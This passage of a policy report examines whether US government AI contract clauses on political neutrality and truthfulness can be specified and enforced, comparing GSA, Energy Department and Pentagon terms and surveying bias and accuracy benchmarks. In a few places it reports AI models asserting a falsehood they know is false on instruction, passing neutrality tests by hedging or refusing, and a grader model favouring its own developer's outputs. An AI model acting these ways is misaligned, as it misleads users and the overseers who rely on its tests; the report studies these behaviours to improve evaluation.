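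GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the official notice of the June proposal, describes the proposal as a draft for gathering feedback before GSA took further action. Venable lists the five questions GSA put to the public. They cover the clause's scope, the clarity of its requirements, the roles of different suppliers, how to pass duties down to subcontractors, and foreign control. None mentions truth-seeking or neutrality.

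The October version has no neutrality duty, and Will reports that it also drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer requests for facts or analysis and to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The word "truthful" no longer appears in this duty.

The new sentence is badly drafted. It ends with "and must acknowledge uncertainty", which grammatically applies to the contractor, although GSA presumably meant the model. The second "must" also makes it unclear whether "reasonable efforts" applies to this requirement. If it doesn't, a single overconfident answer could be a breach. A judge would probably apply the effort standard to the whole sentence, but an agency could argue otherwise.

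Some of the old vocabulary remains elsewhere in the clause. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Will notes that contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", even though GSA deleted the list of principles. A vendor would have to look up the principles in the executive order to know what to document. The vendor must also report within seven days any change that materially increases the bias of the outputs. This duty is easier to apply than a general ban on bias, because the vendor can give the old and new versions the same questions and compare the answers, though the parties would still need to agree on how to measure the difference.

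In the food-assistance example, an agency using the June clause would have had to show that the summary was not neutral. Under the October clause, the agency has no neutrality duty to enforce, but it can suspend the chatbot that afternoon without proving anything, because the government may now do so "at any time". This is roughly the kind of deliberate gap that Bernheim and Whinston's theory predicts.

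But suspension doesn't get the agency its money back. To make the vendor pay for removing the system, the agency has to end the contract for cause, and the vendor pays at most a quarter of the order's value. On a $4 million order, that is $1 million, even if removal costs $3 million. A poor neutrality score might not be enough cause, since the vendor no longer promises neutrality. The agency would probably have to show that the vendor didn't make a reasonable effort on accuracy or breached some other duty.

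GSA issued this version as a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulations that remains policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a formal rule. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley dated October 13, 2026, predicted that GSA would add the clause to its main schedule of contracts in November and start formal rulemaking afterward. Will found that GSA had not yet set dates for the rulemaking. It will include another round of public comment, so the wording may change again.

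The executive order itself hasn't changed, so an agency that buys through GSA may have to add a neutrality term of its own.

### What the critics objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June proposal. The vendor complaints described in Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, were mostly about who controls a model. Palantir, a software company whose platform gives customers access to other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how a third party's AI system functions. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule, arguing that the agency lacked authority to impose a government-wide rule and that the terms were incompatible with normal commercial practice.

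Nvidia said that the duties contractors had to pass down to model publishers would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from government contracts. The publisher of such a model may have no relationship with the government and never receive its data, so it couldn't fulfill those duties. Microsoft was also concerned about third-party and open-source models.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that sell commercial products and services to the government. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that contractors who only operate someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", and that they can't stop a commercial provider from having people review content or force it to disclose the model's intermediate steps.

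Both of those other duties are easy to define, so the Coalition's argument is about its members' lack of control and would apply even if everyone agreed on what "neutral" means. It is a good argument against making a reseller guarantee neutrality, but not against asking the developer to guarantee it. The vendors also complained that terms such as "unbiased AI principles" were vague, and Will reports that some warned they might have to sell to the government through channels outside GSA.

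Other trade associations focused on different parts of the clause. The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026) asked GSA to clarify the clause's scope, narrow its claims over data and intellectual property, and phase in the requirements. ACT (2026), which represents software developers, thanked GSA for excluding common commercial products and clarifying who owns a model's intellectual property. The Coalition's *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), written about the March draft, had suggested adding the clause to individual orders where the work explicitly required AI.

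Civil-liberties groups worried instead that officials could abuse a vague term. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Upturn told GSA in a joint letter that the principles were one of their main concerns. Will quotes CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries as saying that the October version will have "significantly fewer harmful effects". But Anex-Ries thinks an administration with a political agenda could still pressure a vendor by interpreting "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" broadly.

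Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing models for bias but told Will that the meaning of "unsolicited ideological content" is unclear and could differ from person to person. McSherry fears that officials will label some content ideological and refuse to work with a company that produces it. The law firm Baker Botts raised a related problem with the March draft. State laws increasingly require companies to test for bias between demographic groups, and a federal official might treat that testing as prohibited ideological content, which would put the vendor in trouble with the federal government for following state law.

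These concerns can hold even if nobody can prove a violation in court. An agency that can suspend a product at any time doesn't have to prove one, and a vendor that depends on federal sales may change its model to avoid suspension. A term can therefore be too vague for a judge to enforce and still influence what a chatbot writes. McSherry proposes requirements that contractors and the "relatively educated public" can understand.

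Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, came closest to saying that neutrality can't be specified. When GSA removed most of the references to the principles, Tillipman responded "Hallelujah". Tillipman told Will that the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", although the executive order limits how far GSA can go. A GSA spokesperson said that the agency wanted to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify definitions and obligations, and improve "commercial workability". Those reasons could apply to almost any change to the clause, and don't explain why GSA dropped neutrality in particular.

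### Agencies that kept the principles

While GSA was still revising its drafts, the Energy Department wrote its own clause. The department's *Implementation of OMB Memo M-26-04* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, told them to start using the clause immediately. The clause rewords both principles, and its version of neutrality is more precise than the order's. The system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behavior. "Systematically" suggests that one lopsided answer wouldn't breach the clause, and "default" allows the system to write a partisan speech when a user asks for one.

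A later paragraph partly undoes this by requiring the contractor to "ensure" that default responses do not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. It omits the word "systematically", so the food-assistance summary might comply with the first paragraph but breach this one.

"Any viewpoint" is also very broad. If an employee asks the model whether vaccines cause autism, an accurate answer disadvantages the people who believe they do. The clause's truth-seeking terms call for the accurate answer, but its neutrality terms, read literally, forbid it. No sensible official would enforce them that way, but the clause relies on the official's judgment to prevent it.

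The department asks for less on accuracy. The contractor warrants only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs, and it must make reasonable corrections if the government reports repeated or systemic errors. The clause therefore requires a result on neutrality but only a process on accuracy, even though results on accuracy are easier to prove. The economic theory would suggest requiring a result on accuracy and a process on neutrality.

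The testing terms have gaps as well. The contractor must run tests for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, including paired-prompt tests where feasible. It must use "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", a phrase that leaves unclear whether the contractor or the government writes the questions. The clause sets no passing score. The letter also directs officials to set minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance when they invite bids, but its requirements for bias are mandatory testing and a plan to reduce it. The department seems to expect that its officials can choose a number for accuracy but not for neutrality.

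The enforcement terms are more useful. If the government "reasonably determines" that the contractor has materially failed to comply, the contractor has a set period to submit and carry out a plan to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the government can withhold payment, suspend part of the system, record the failure for future bids or end the contract. Because of the words "reasonably determines", a court might only have to decide whether the government had reasonable grounds, such as a documented test and a consistent method, which is easier than deciding whether the chatbot was neutral.

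The clause shows that an agency can write a neutrality duty in some detail. It is weaker evidence that vendors will accept one, since the department issued it as an instruction to its own officials. It also doesn't apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of its national laboratories.

The Pentagon also kept the principles but left more of the wording open. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports on a memorandum of October 20, the day after GSA's clause took effect. The memorandum calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and provides three templates. Officials use the first to choose which transparency requirements apply to a purchase. The second lists the documents bidders must provide to demonstrate compliance, and the third provides contract language. Each part of the department can adapt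 the templates to the purchase and its level of risk.

This follows OMB's emphasis on documents. The guidance also suggests that contracts define their key terms, which leaves the definition of neutrality to whoever drafts each contract. A sentence on accuracy would probably be enough for an office buying a tool to summarize maintenance logs, but an office buying a general chatbot for thousands of employees would face the same problem as GSA. Offices may also choose different definitions, and a vendor might then need several versions of one product.

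### Earlier and foreign terms

In its 2024 memorandum, which included best practices against harmful content, OMB didn't ask vendors to guarantee a value either. OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025, three months before the executive order, so the order's principles didn't displace it. Some words in the 2024 terms, such as "illegal", are much easier to apply than "ideological".

The European Commission's model clauses make values easier to test than the US clauses do, because they link to existing law and use agreed thresholds. But they cover less. A slightly slanted summary of a policy debate would usually fall outside them, because it wouldn't threaten anyone's safety or fundamental rights, or amount to illegal discrimination. The Commission's clauses can be more exact partly because they don't try to define political neutrality.

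### Why GSA's terms became weaker

GSA may have dropped the neutrality duty because nobody could make it workable, or because vendors didn't want it. We can't tell which from the public comments, because they are advocacy and don't record what companies and officials told each other in private.

Commercial pressure probably explains much of this. Between March and October, GSA also narrowed its license to use contractors' systems, relaxed a ban on foreign components and limited the duties that contractors must pass down to subcontractors. GSA could have defined all of those terms precisely, but vendors still objected because compliance would have been expensive or impractical. Some got what they asked for. Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and Will reports that the October duties reach only subcontractors that handle government data. Vendors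 would have similar reasons to resist a neutrality duty even if it were clear.

But GSA handled neutrality differently from the other disputed terms, which it clarified after critics found them unclear. Tillipman had proposed deciding which records of the government's AI use deserve protection by whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this even if no single record reveals it. GSA put nearly the same test into the October clause as a definition of "government usage context". *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* also lists new definitions of a fully open model, an open-weight model and an open component. For neutrality, GSA tried an effort standard, then a flat duty with a list of methods, and finally removed the duty.

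Lobbying alone also doesn't easily explain the June draft, in which GSA strengthened the neutrality duty while giving vendors much of what they wanted elsewhere. The record suggests that the difficulty of specifying neutrality contributed to its removal, along with the vendors' objections. It doesn't show that neutrality can't be specified. GSA was writing a single clause for many agencies and products, which is harder than writing one for an agency buying one chatbot for one purpose, and deleting a sentence may have been the quickest way to end the argument.

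A dispute over the Energy Department's clause would be more informative, because a judge would have to decide what its words require. The D.C. Circuit's decision backing the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain doesn't help answer that question. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the court relied on a broad reading of a supply-chain security law. The decision may also make contractors more careful about publicizing their disagreements with the Pentagon. If so, a vendor that objects to an agency's reading of "neutral" may prefer to change its model quietly.

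## Measurement studies: can neutrality and truthfulness be tested?

A judge applying the Energy Department's clause would rely heavily on test results, because the clause requires tests for bias without setting a passing score. A test can settle such a case only if both parties would accept it before knowing the result. They are more likely to accept it if other testers get the same result for the same model, and if a model can't pass by giving empty answers.

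The administration hasn't explained how to measure ideological bias, as Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, points out in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Developers, academics and journalists have built their own tests.

### Political quizzes

In the earliest tests, researchers gave models political quizzes. The best known, the Political Compass, places people on two scales, left to right and authoritarian to libertarian, based on how far they agree with a list of statements. In 2024, Röttger and co-authors showed that rewording such a quiz could change a model's answers considerably.

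Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. The study sampled 300 combinations of instructions, answer formats, option orders and other details. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format each significantly affected a model's position. Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, reports steadier results from 16 leading models that took one quiz dozens of times. Reordering and rewording the questions barely changed their results.

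The two findings are compatible, because Chatterjee varied more of the setup and used different models. Quizzes can probably detect a model's general direction. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used them to compare seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. But a contract needs a stable score. Agencies also buy chatbots for work other than answering quizzes, and a model that picks "agree" on a form may still write a balanced memo.

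### The developers' tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test made of ordinary questions. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, which range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. On immigration, for example, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security and humanitarian concerns, while the charged conservative one asserts that the country is being invaded. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It looks for five faults:

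- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's view;
- giving political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than the other;
- refusing without a good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. The scale therefore has no natural passing mark, and those answers would fail a contract that required a perfect score.

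OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 1 in 10,000 ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most answers have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias without contradicting the estimate. The test also leaves out web search, although an agency's chatbot could pick up a slant from the pages it finds.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the best-known paired-prompt test. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, across nine kinds of task, including essays, analysis and jokes. In a pair, one request might ask Claude to argue for the Democratic health policy and the other to argue for the Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. It separately recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged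 opposing views.

In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably change the result.

Scores have since risen. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor. At that level the test can hardly distinguish between good models. Anthropic also warns that older models' scores change between reports because it keeps updating the evaluation, so a contract that requires 95% would have to name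 a version of the evaluation.

The overall score also doesn't show which side a model favors, if any. A model that scores 95% fails about 68 of the 1,350 pairs. Those failures might be split evenly between left and right, or the model might have given conservatives the worse answer every time. An agency that wants to know should ask for the failures broken down by side.

### Asking readers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall let the public decide what counts as slanted. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans on answers from 24 models. People compared pairs of answers on 30 political topics without knowing which model wrote each one.

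Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, adds that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, with about four times the slant of Google's, and the models from Elon Musk's company, xAI, second. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

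This method comes closest to a standard that both sides might accept, because people from both parties judge the answers and mostly agree. Courts also use surveys in trademark cases to find out whether consumers confuse two brands. But Hall concedes that people may consider a factually wrong answer neutral or a correct one slanted. Surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat regularly, and Hall doesn't think an AI system can yet predict people's judgments accurately enough to replace the surveys.

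In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put questions from the same study to six newer models and limited each answer to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked each answer as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. To check for consistency, the *Post* asked each question five times and had a small OpenAI model sort the answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

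The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

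Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room to add context. The length limit probably made answers more one-sided, but balanced answers were still possible, since Gemini nearly always included both sides. An agency that wants two-page briefings would still learn more from a test with two-page answers.

### Tone as well as help

Two answers can be equally long and helpful and still differ in tone. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 50 pairs of matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. A model is asked to argue for and against each subject. GPT-5.5 then compares the answers using a list of 38 techniques, such as quoting only favorable studies and choosing an opponent's most embarrassing supporters as examples, to produce a score for "sentiment consistency".

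In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam, offering to criticize particular practices instead. Each answer is defensible by itself, so a user who saw only one would have no reason to complain. Similarly, to tell whether the food-assistance summary is biased, the employee would need to see how the chatbot handles a comparable program that the other party dislikes.

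No leading model scored above 48% for sentiment consistency, but the scores depend on how strict the judge is. Phan and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed the same whichever leading model did the judging, although judges differed in how much asymmetry they counted as bias. An agency could therefore use the ranking to compare bids, but to enforce a minimum score it would also have to specify the judge.

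Their second score, "helpfulness consistency", has a misleading name. The judge grades each answer separately and then averages the grades, so a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other can score the same as one that half helps both. The paired comparison in Anthropic's test is better at detecting such unequal treatment.

### Whether the tests agree

Phan and colleagues also reran Anthropic's test on newer models. The *Post* tested four of those models too, so their results on the two tests can be compared.

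| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (*Post*) | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test, rerun) | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Gemini does best in three of the four columns. For the other three models, the *Post*'s order is the reverse of the order for even-handedness and sentiment. GPT-5.5 is the worst of the four in the *Post*'s test but within a point of the best in Anthropic's. The *Post* column measures balance imperfectly because it leaves out answers with only right-leaning arguments, which Grok gave more often than any other model. Including those answers would make Grok look worse, but it wouldn't bring GPT-5.5 close to Gemini.

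These results are compatible. GPT-5.5 tends to argue for a single-payer system when asked an open question about health care, but it usually helps both sides equally well when asked to write an essay for either. The *Post* measured whether a model's default answers are balanced, and Anthropic measured whether a model treats mirrored requests equally. Both are ordinary meanings of "neutral", so a vendor selling GPT-5.5 could cite Anthropic's test, an unhappy agency could cite the *Post*'s, and both would be reporting real results.

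The wording of the contract could determine which kind of test applies. The Energy Department's ban on favoring a viewpoint in "default behavior" fits the *Post*'s kind of question better, although the same clause also calls for paired prompts. GSA's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" also concerns what a model produces without being asked.

Results also vary widely between versions of one company's models. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's original test, and Grok 4.3 scored 53% in the rerun. The version, the settings and the grader had all changed, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the model. In Phan and colleagues' own test, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest sentiment score of the leading models and Grok 4.3 had the lowest.

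Grok's political leaning looked very different again in another test in October 2026. Convovo, a design studio led by a Cornell professor, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, both with web search, whom to vote for in US elections and told them to name one candidate without hedging. It asked about 479 races three times each (林, 2026, *AI也有政黨傾向？*). When GPT picked a major-party candidate, it picked the Democrat 97% of the time, while Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time. In June, Grok 4.3 had given left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

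The new version may lean further right, but the method was also very different. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok often drew on conservative websites, including a Christian conservative voter guide that appeared in 39% of its answers. When Convovo turned off the search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused to choose all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, the results don't show whether the search or the missing names had made Grok willing to choose.

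OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT and Grok apps did refuse to answer the same question. The objection is fair for ChatGPT, but weaker when an agency builds its own chatbot through the developer interface. The contract should require testing the product as the agency will use it, with the same system prompt and search tools.

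Findings also depend on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test of six models on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers gave the models 77 kinds of writing task, sorted about 148,000 texts into positive, negative and neutral, and compared them with the positions of Sweden's parties. They found no clear preference for any party. GPT stood out for writing mostly neutral texts, and Grok was the only clear outlier, especially on migration, crime and gender. In Denmark, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) is more critical, warning that chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice.

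### How far graders agree

Most of these tests use one model to grade another, because paying people to read thousands of long answers is expensive. When Anthropic checked its grader on a sample of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. The disagreements also follow a pattern. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked (for instance, it only said the issue was complex), or in which one side's argument was noticeably more persuasive. Claude failed both kinds. The parties to a contract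 would have to choose between these readings, which is partly a choice about what "neutral" means.

A grader might also favor its own developer's models. Anthropic tested for this by showing Claude the same transcripts of bad behavior and telling it that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient toward transcripts attributed to Claude, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10. This difference is too small to explain large gaps between models, although it could matter to a vendor whose score is just below a threshold.

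### Scoring well by saying less

A model can look neutral by refusing to answer, or by hedging until its answers have no substance. To account for this, Phan and colleagues use two scores, sentiment consistency and helpfulness. A model that answers everything with the same caution does well on the first and badly on the second. When they added Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions to Claude's system prompt, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness fell by about as much. A contract that specified only sentiment consistency would reward the vendor for making the product less useful.

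Anthropic counts refusals separately from even-handedness. In its 2025 test, Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% and Grok 4 refused almost none. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% in September 2026, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5, so its higher even-handedness score didn't come from refusing more often.

Refusing to answer about only one side is a measurable slant, though a model can also hide a slant by refusing both. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares how models treat legally equivalent situations that involve different countries. The two Qwen3.5 models with the largest gaps rejected the question's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. Leaving out the pairs with refusals or rejected premises made both models look much more even-handed. Convovo's headline percentages also leave out refusals, which made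 up 22% of GPT's answers and 26% of Grok's. The contract has to specify whether refusals count.

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a test of stereotypes, shows more exactly how much hedging reduces accuracy, because its questions have correct answers. A model reads a short passage about, for example, an old man and a young man, and must say which of them was forgetful. Some passages contain the answer, and for the rest the correct reply is that it cannot be determined. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.4% right when the passage contained the answer, down from 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Almost the entire drop came from replying "cannot be determined." Yet its bias score on those questions was 1.93%, close to the ideal of zero. A vendor could therefore meet a limit on the bias score with a model that gets more than a quarter of those questions wrong.

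Readers may reward hedging too. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers and rated them as better. According to Harrison, those answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful consideration". In the example Harrison gives, the answers also presented real arguments from both sides, but a vendor could supply the words without the arguments.

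### Who designed the tests

Nearly every tester had some stake in the result. OpenAI tested only its own models and graded them with its own model. Anthropic had good reason to want a high score, since it published its test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). However, two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, which suggests that Anthropic didn't design the test just to win. It also released the questions and the grading instructions, which allowed Phan and colleagues to rerun the test and publish a poor result for Grok 4.3. Phan and colleagues were promoting a training method, and the model they trained with it came first on their own test.

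Political groups also test models. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative organization, disputed OpenAI's finding that bias appears mainly with charged questions. One of its prompts asked for a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown, then told the model to explain the answer. The group is right that the wording isn't emotionally charged, but it presses the model to name a party first. A model could still reply "both" and use the explanation to give each side's case, so the prompt mainly tests whether a model takes a side under pressure.

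The *Post* had less obvious reason to favor a result. It has a content partnership with OpenAI, but OpenAI's model did worst. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers that the *Post* got from Gemini. The *Post* published its code, so others can inspect the method. Because models change and answers vary, an agency would need to keep the exact version, the settings and every answer for a result to hold up in a dispute months later.

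### Truthfulness when there is an answer key

Accuracy is easier to test than neutrality because the tester can know the right answer beforehand. AA-Omniscience, a current test of accuracy, asks a model questions on 41 topics without letting it search the web. The grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. Anthropic's September system card reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, about the same as Mythos 5 and better than any other Claude model. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, so it got more questions right and also more wrong.

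A net score can hide a difference that matters to an agency. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and 13% incorrectly, and abstains on the rest. Another answers 77% correctly and 20% incorrectly. Both score 0.57, but the second gives caseworkers seven more wrong answers per hundred questions. A contract could avoid the problem by setting a separate limit on wrong answers.

Many tests give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", which encourages guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits what it doesn't know and about 70 if it guesses, but guessing also produces about 30 confident errors. Kalai and co-authors argued in 2025 that this kind of scoring is a major reason models state falsehoods confidently. Developers train and choose models to do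 well on these tests, and so end up with models that guess.

The remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points, then a model that is right with probability *p* gains by answering only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(k + 1).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess. The net score for AA-Omniscience sets the penalty, *k*, at 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. An agency that wants answers only when the model is more than 90% sure would set *k* at 9. The executive order requires models to acknowledge uncertainty but doesn't specify how unsure a model must be before it does so, and choosing *k* is one way to settle that.

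Abstaining is a crude way to express doubt. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If only 60% of them are right, it is overconfident. An agency can measure this by asking the model for a percentage with each answer, but it needs many questions, because a single wrong answer given with 80% confidence doesn't show that the model is poorly calibrated.

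A general test also can't establish how accurate a model will be in a particular office. AA-Omniscience tests memory, while agency chatbots often look up documents. A food-assistance office would learn more by testing the model on several hundred questions about its own rules, with answers taken from its manuals. If the model got 4% of 500 such questions wrong, the margin of error would be a little under two percentage points either way. The office would have to update the answers whenever the rules changed and keep the questions away from anyone training the model.

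MASK tests honesty, meaning whether a model says what it believes, which accuracy tests don't measure. It first establishes what a model takes to be true, then uses a system prompt or a user's message to push the model to say the opposite. Mythos 5.1 said the opposite more often than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt instructed it to, the model wrote that the moon landing was fake, after noting in its reasoning that the claim was false but probably harmless. A vendor could reasonably reply that whoever wrote the system prompt caused the falsehood, so a contract that promises truthful answers should specify whose instructions the test will use. MASK can't detect sincere mistakes, because a model passes if it says what it believes, even when the belief is false.

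### Truthfulness when experts disagree

No answer key exists for whether a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment in a particular rural county. Hall told the *Post* that most political questions are unlike asking for the speed of light, because people have to add their values to the facts. The truth-seeking principle covers both kinds of question, but accuracy scores apply only to those with a known answer, such as the speed of light.

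Testers can still check parts of an answer to a disputed question. They can verify that the studies it cites exist and found what the model claims. They can ask a panel of economists to list the main positions in advance, then check whether the answer includes them. The economists may disagree about which studies deserve attention, but they would probably recognize an answer that presented one camp's view as settled. An agency can also record the probabilities the model gives in forecasts and compare them with what happens, although the contract may end before the outcomes are known.

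Tests of neutrality can also conflict with truthfulness. Anthropic's grader checks whether both answers give similarly strong evidence. If a model gives stronger evidence that voter impersonation is rare than that it is common, the grader may mark it down even though it described the evidence correctly. In the *Post*'s test, only Gemini offered an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, and this counted in its favor as a two-sided answer. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in that test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer may sometimes be better. Phan and colleagues cite earlier research in which training models to be truthful made them lean further left. If that holds for current models, a vendor that improves its model's accuracy could lower its neutrality score.

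An agency can reduce the conflict by sorting the questions before testing. Questions with established answers would go into an accuracy test and questions about values into a neutrality test, just as Stray and colleagues apply neutrality only to values. The parties will disagree about where some questions belong, but they can have that argument before signing, when neither knows how the model will score.

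### What a judge could verify now

| Part of the two principles | Can a test verify it today? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on settled facts | Yes, with an agreed answer key | Too few questions, or outdated answers |
| Admitting ignorance | Yes, if the contract sets the cost of a wrong answer | Stated confidence that doesn't match results |
| Equal help with mirrored requests | Yes, for fixed prompts and a named grader | Two leading graders disagreed on 8% of pairs, and people on 15% |
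| Balance in default answers | Partly, for fixed questions and answer lengths | Results that companies can't reproduce |
| Equal tone and framing | Only by a particular judge's standard | Judges that differ in strictness |
| Fair treatment of questions that divide experts | Only in part, by checking sources and coverage | Disagreement among the experts |
| No *intentional* encoding of ideology | No, because answers don't reveal intent | Not applicable |

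Sampling error is the smallest of these problems. With 1,350 pairs, a score of 95% has a margin of error of only about one percentage point. Changing the grader can matter more, and switching to another reasonable test can move a model from near the top of the ranking to the bottom. A judge could therefore decide whether a vendor had kept a promise to score 95% on a named version of the paired-prompt test, but would have much less basis for deciding whether the model was "neutral".

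The agency in the food-assistance example could repeatedly ask the chatbot for a case for work requirements and a case against them, then have the results compared by a grader that the agency and the vendor had both accepted. If the chatbot kept writing a weaker case for one side, the agency would have good evidence of unequal treatment. If the cases were equally strong, the vendor would have a good defense against that charge, but the employee could still object that the chatbot wrote nine sentences against work requirements and four in favor when nobody had asked it to take a side.

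## Experiments on models trained or told to follow written rules

Suppose the vendor agrees with the employee that the food-assistance summary was unfair and writes a rule: "When you describe a policy dispute, treat both sides fairly." Whether the vendor puts the rule in the system prompt or trains the model on it, a model has to work out what "fairly" requires.

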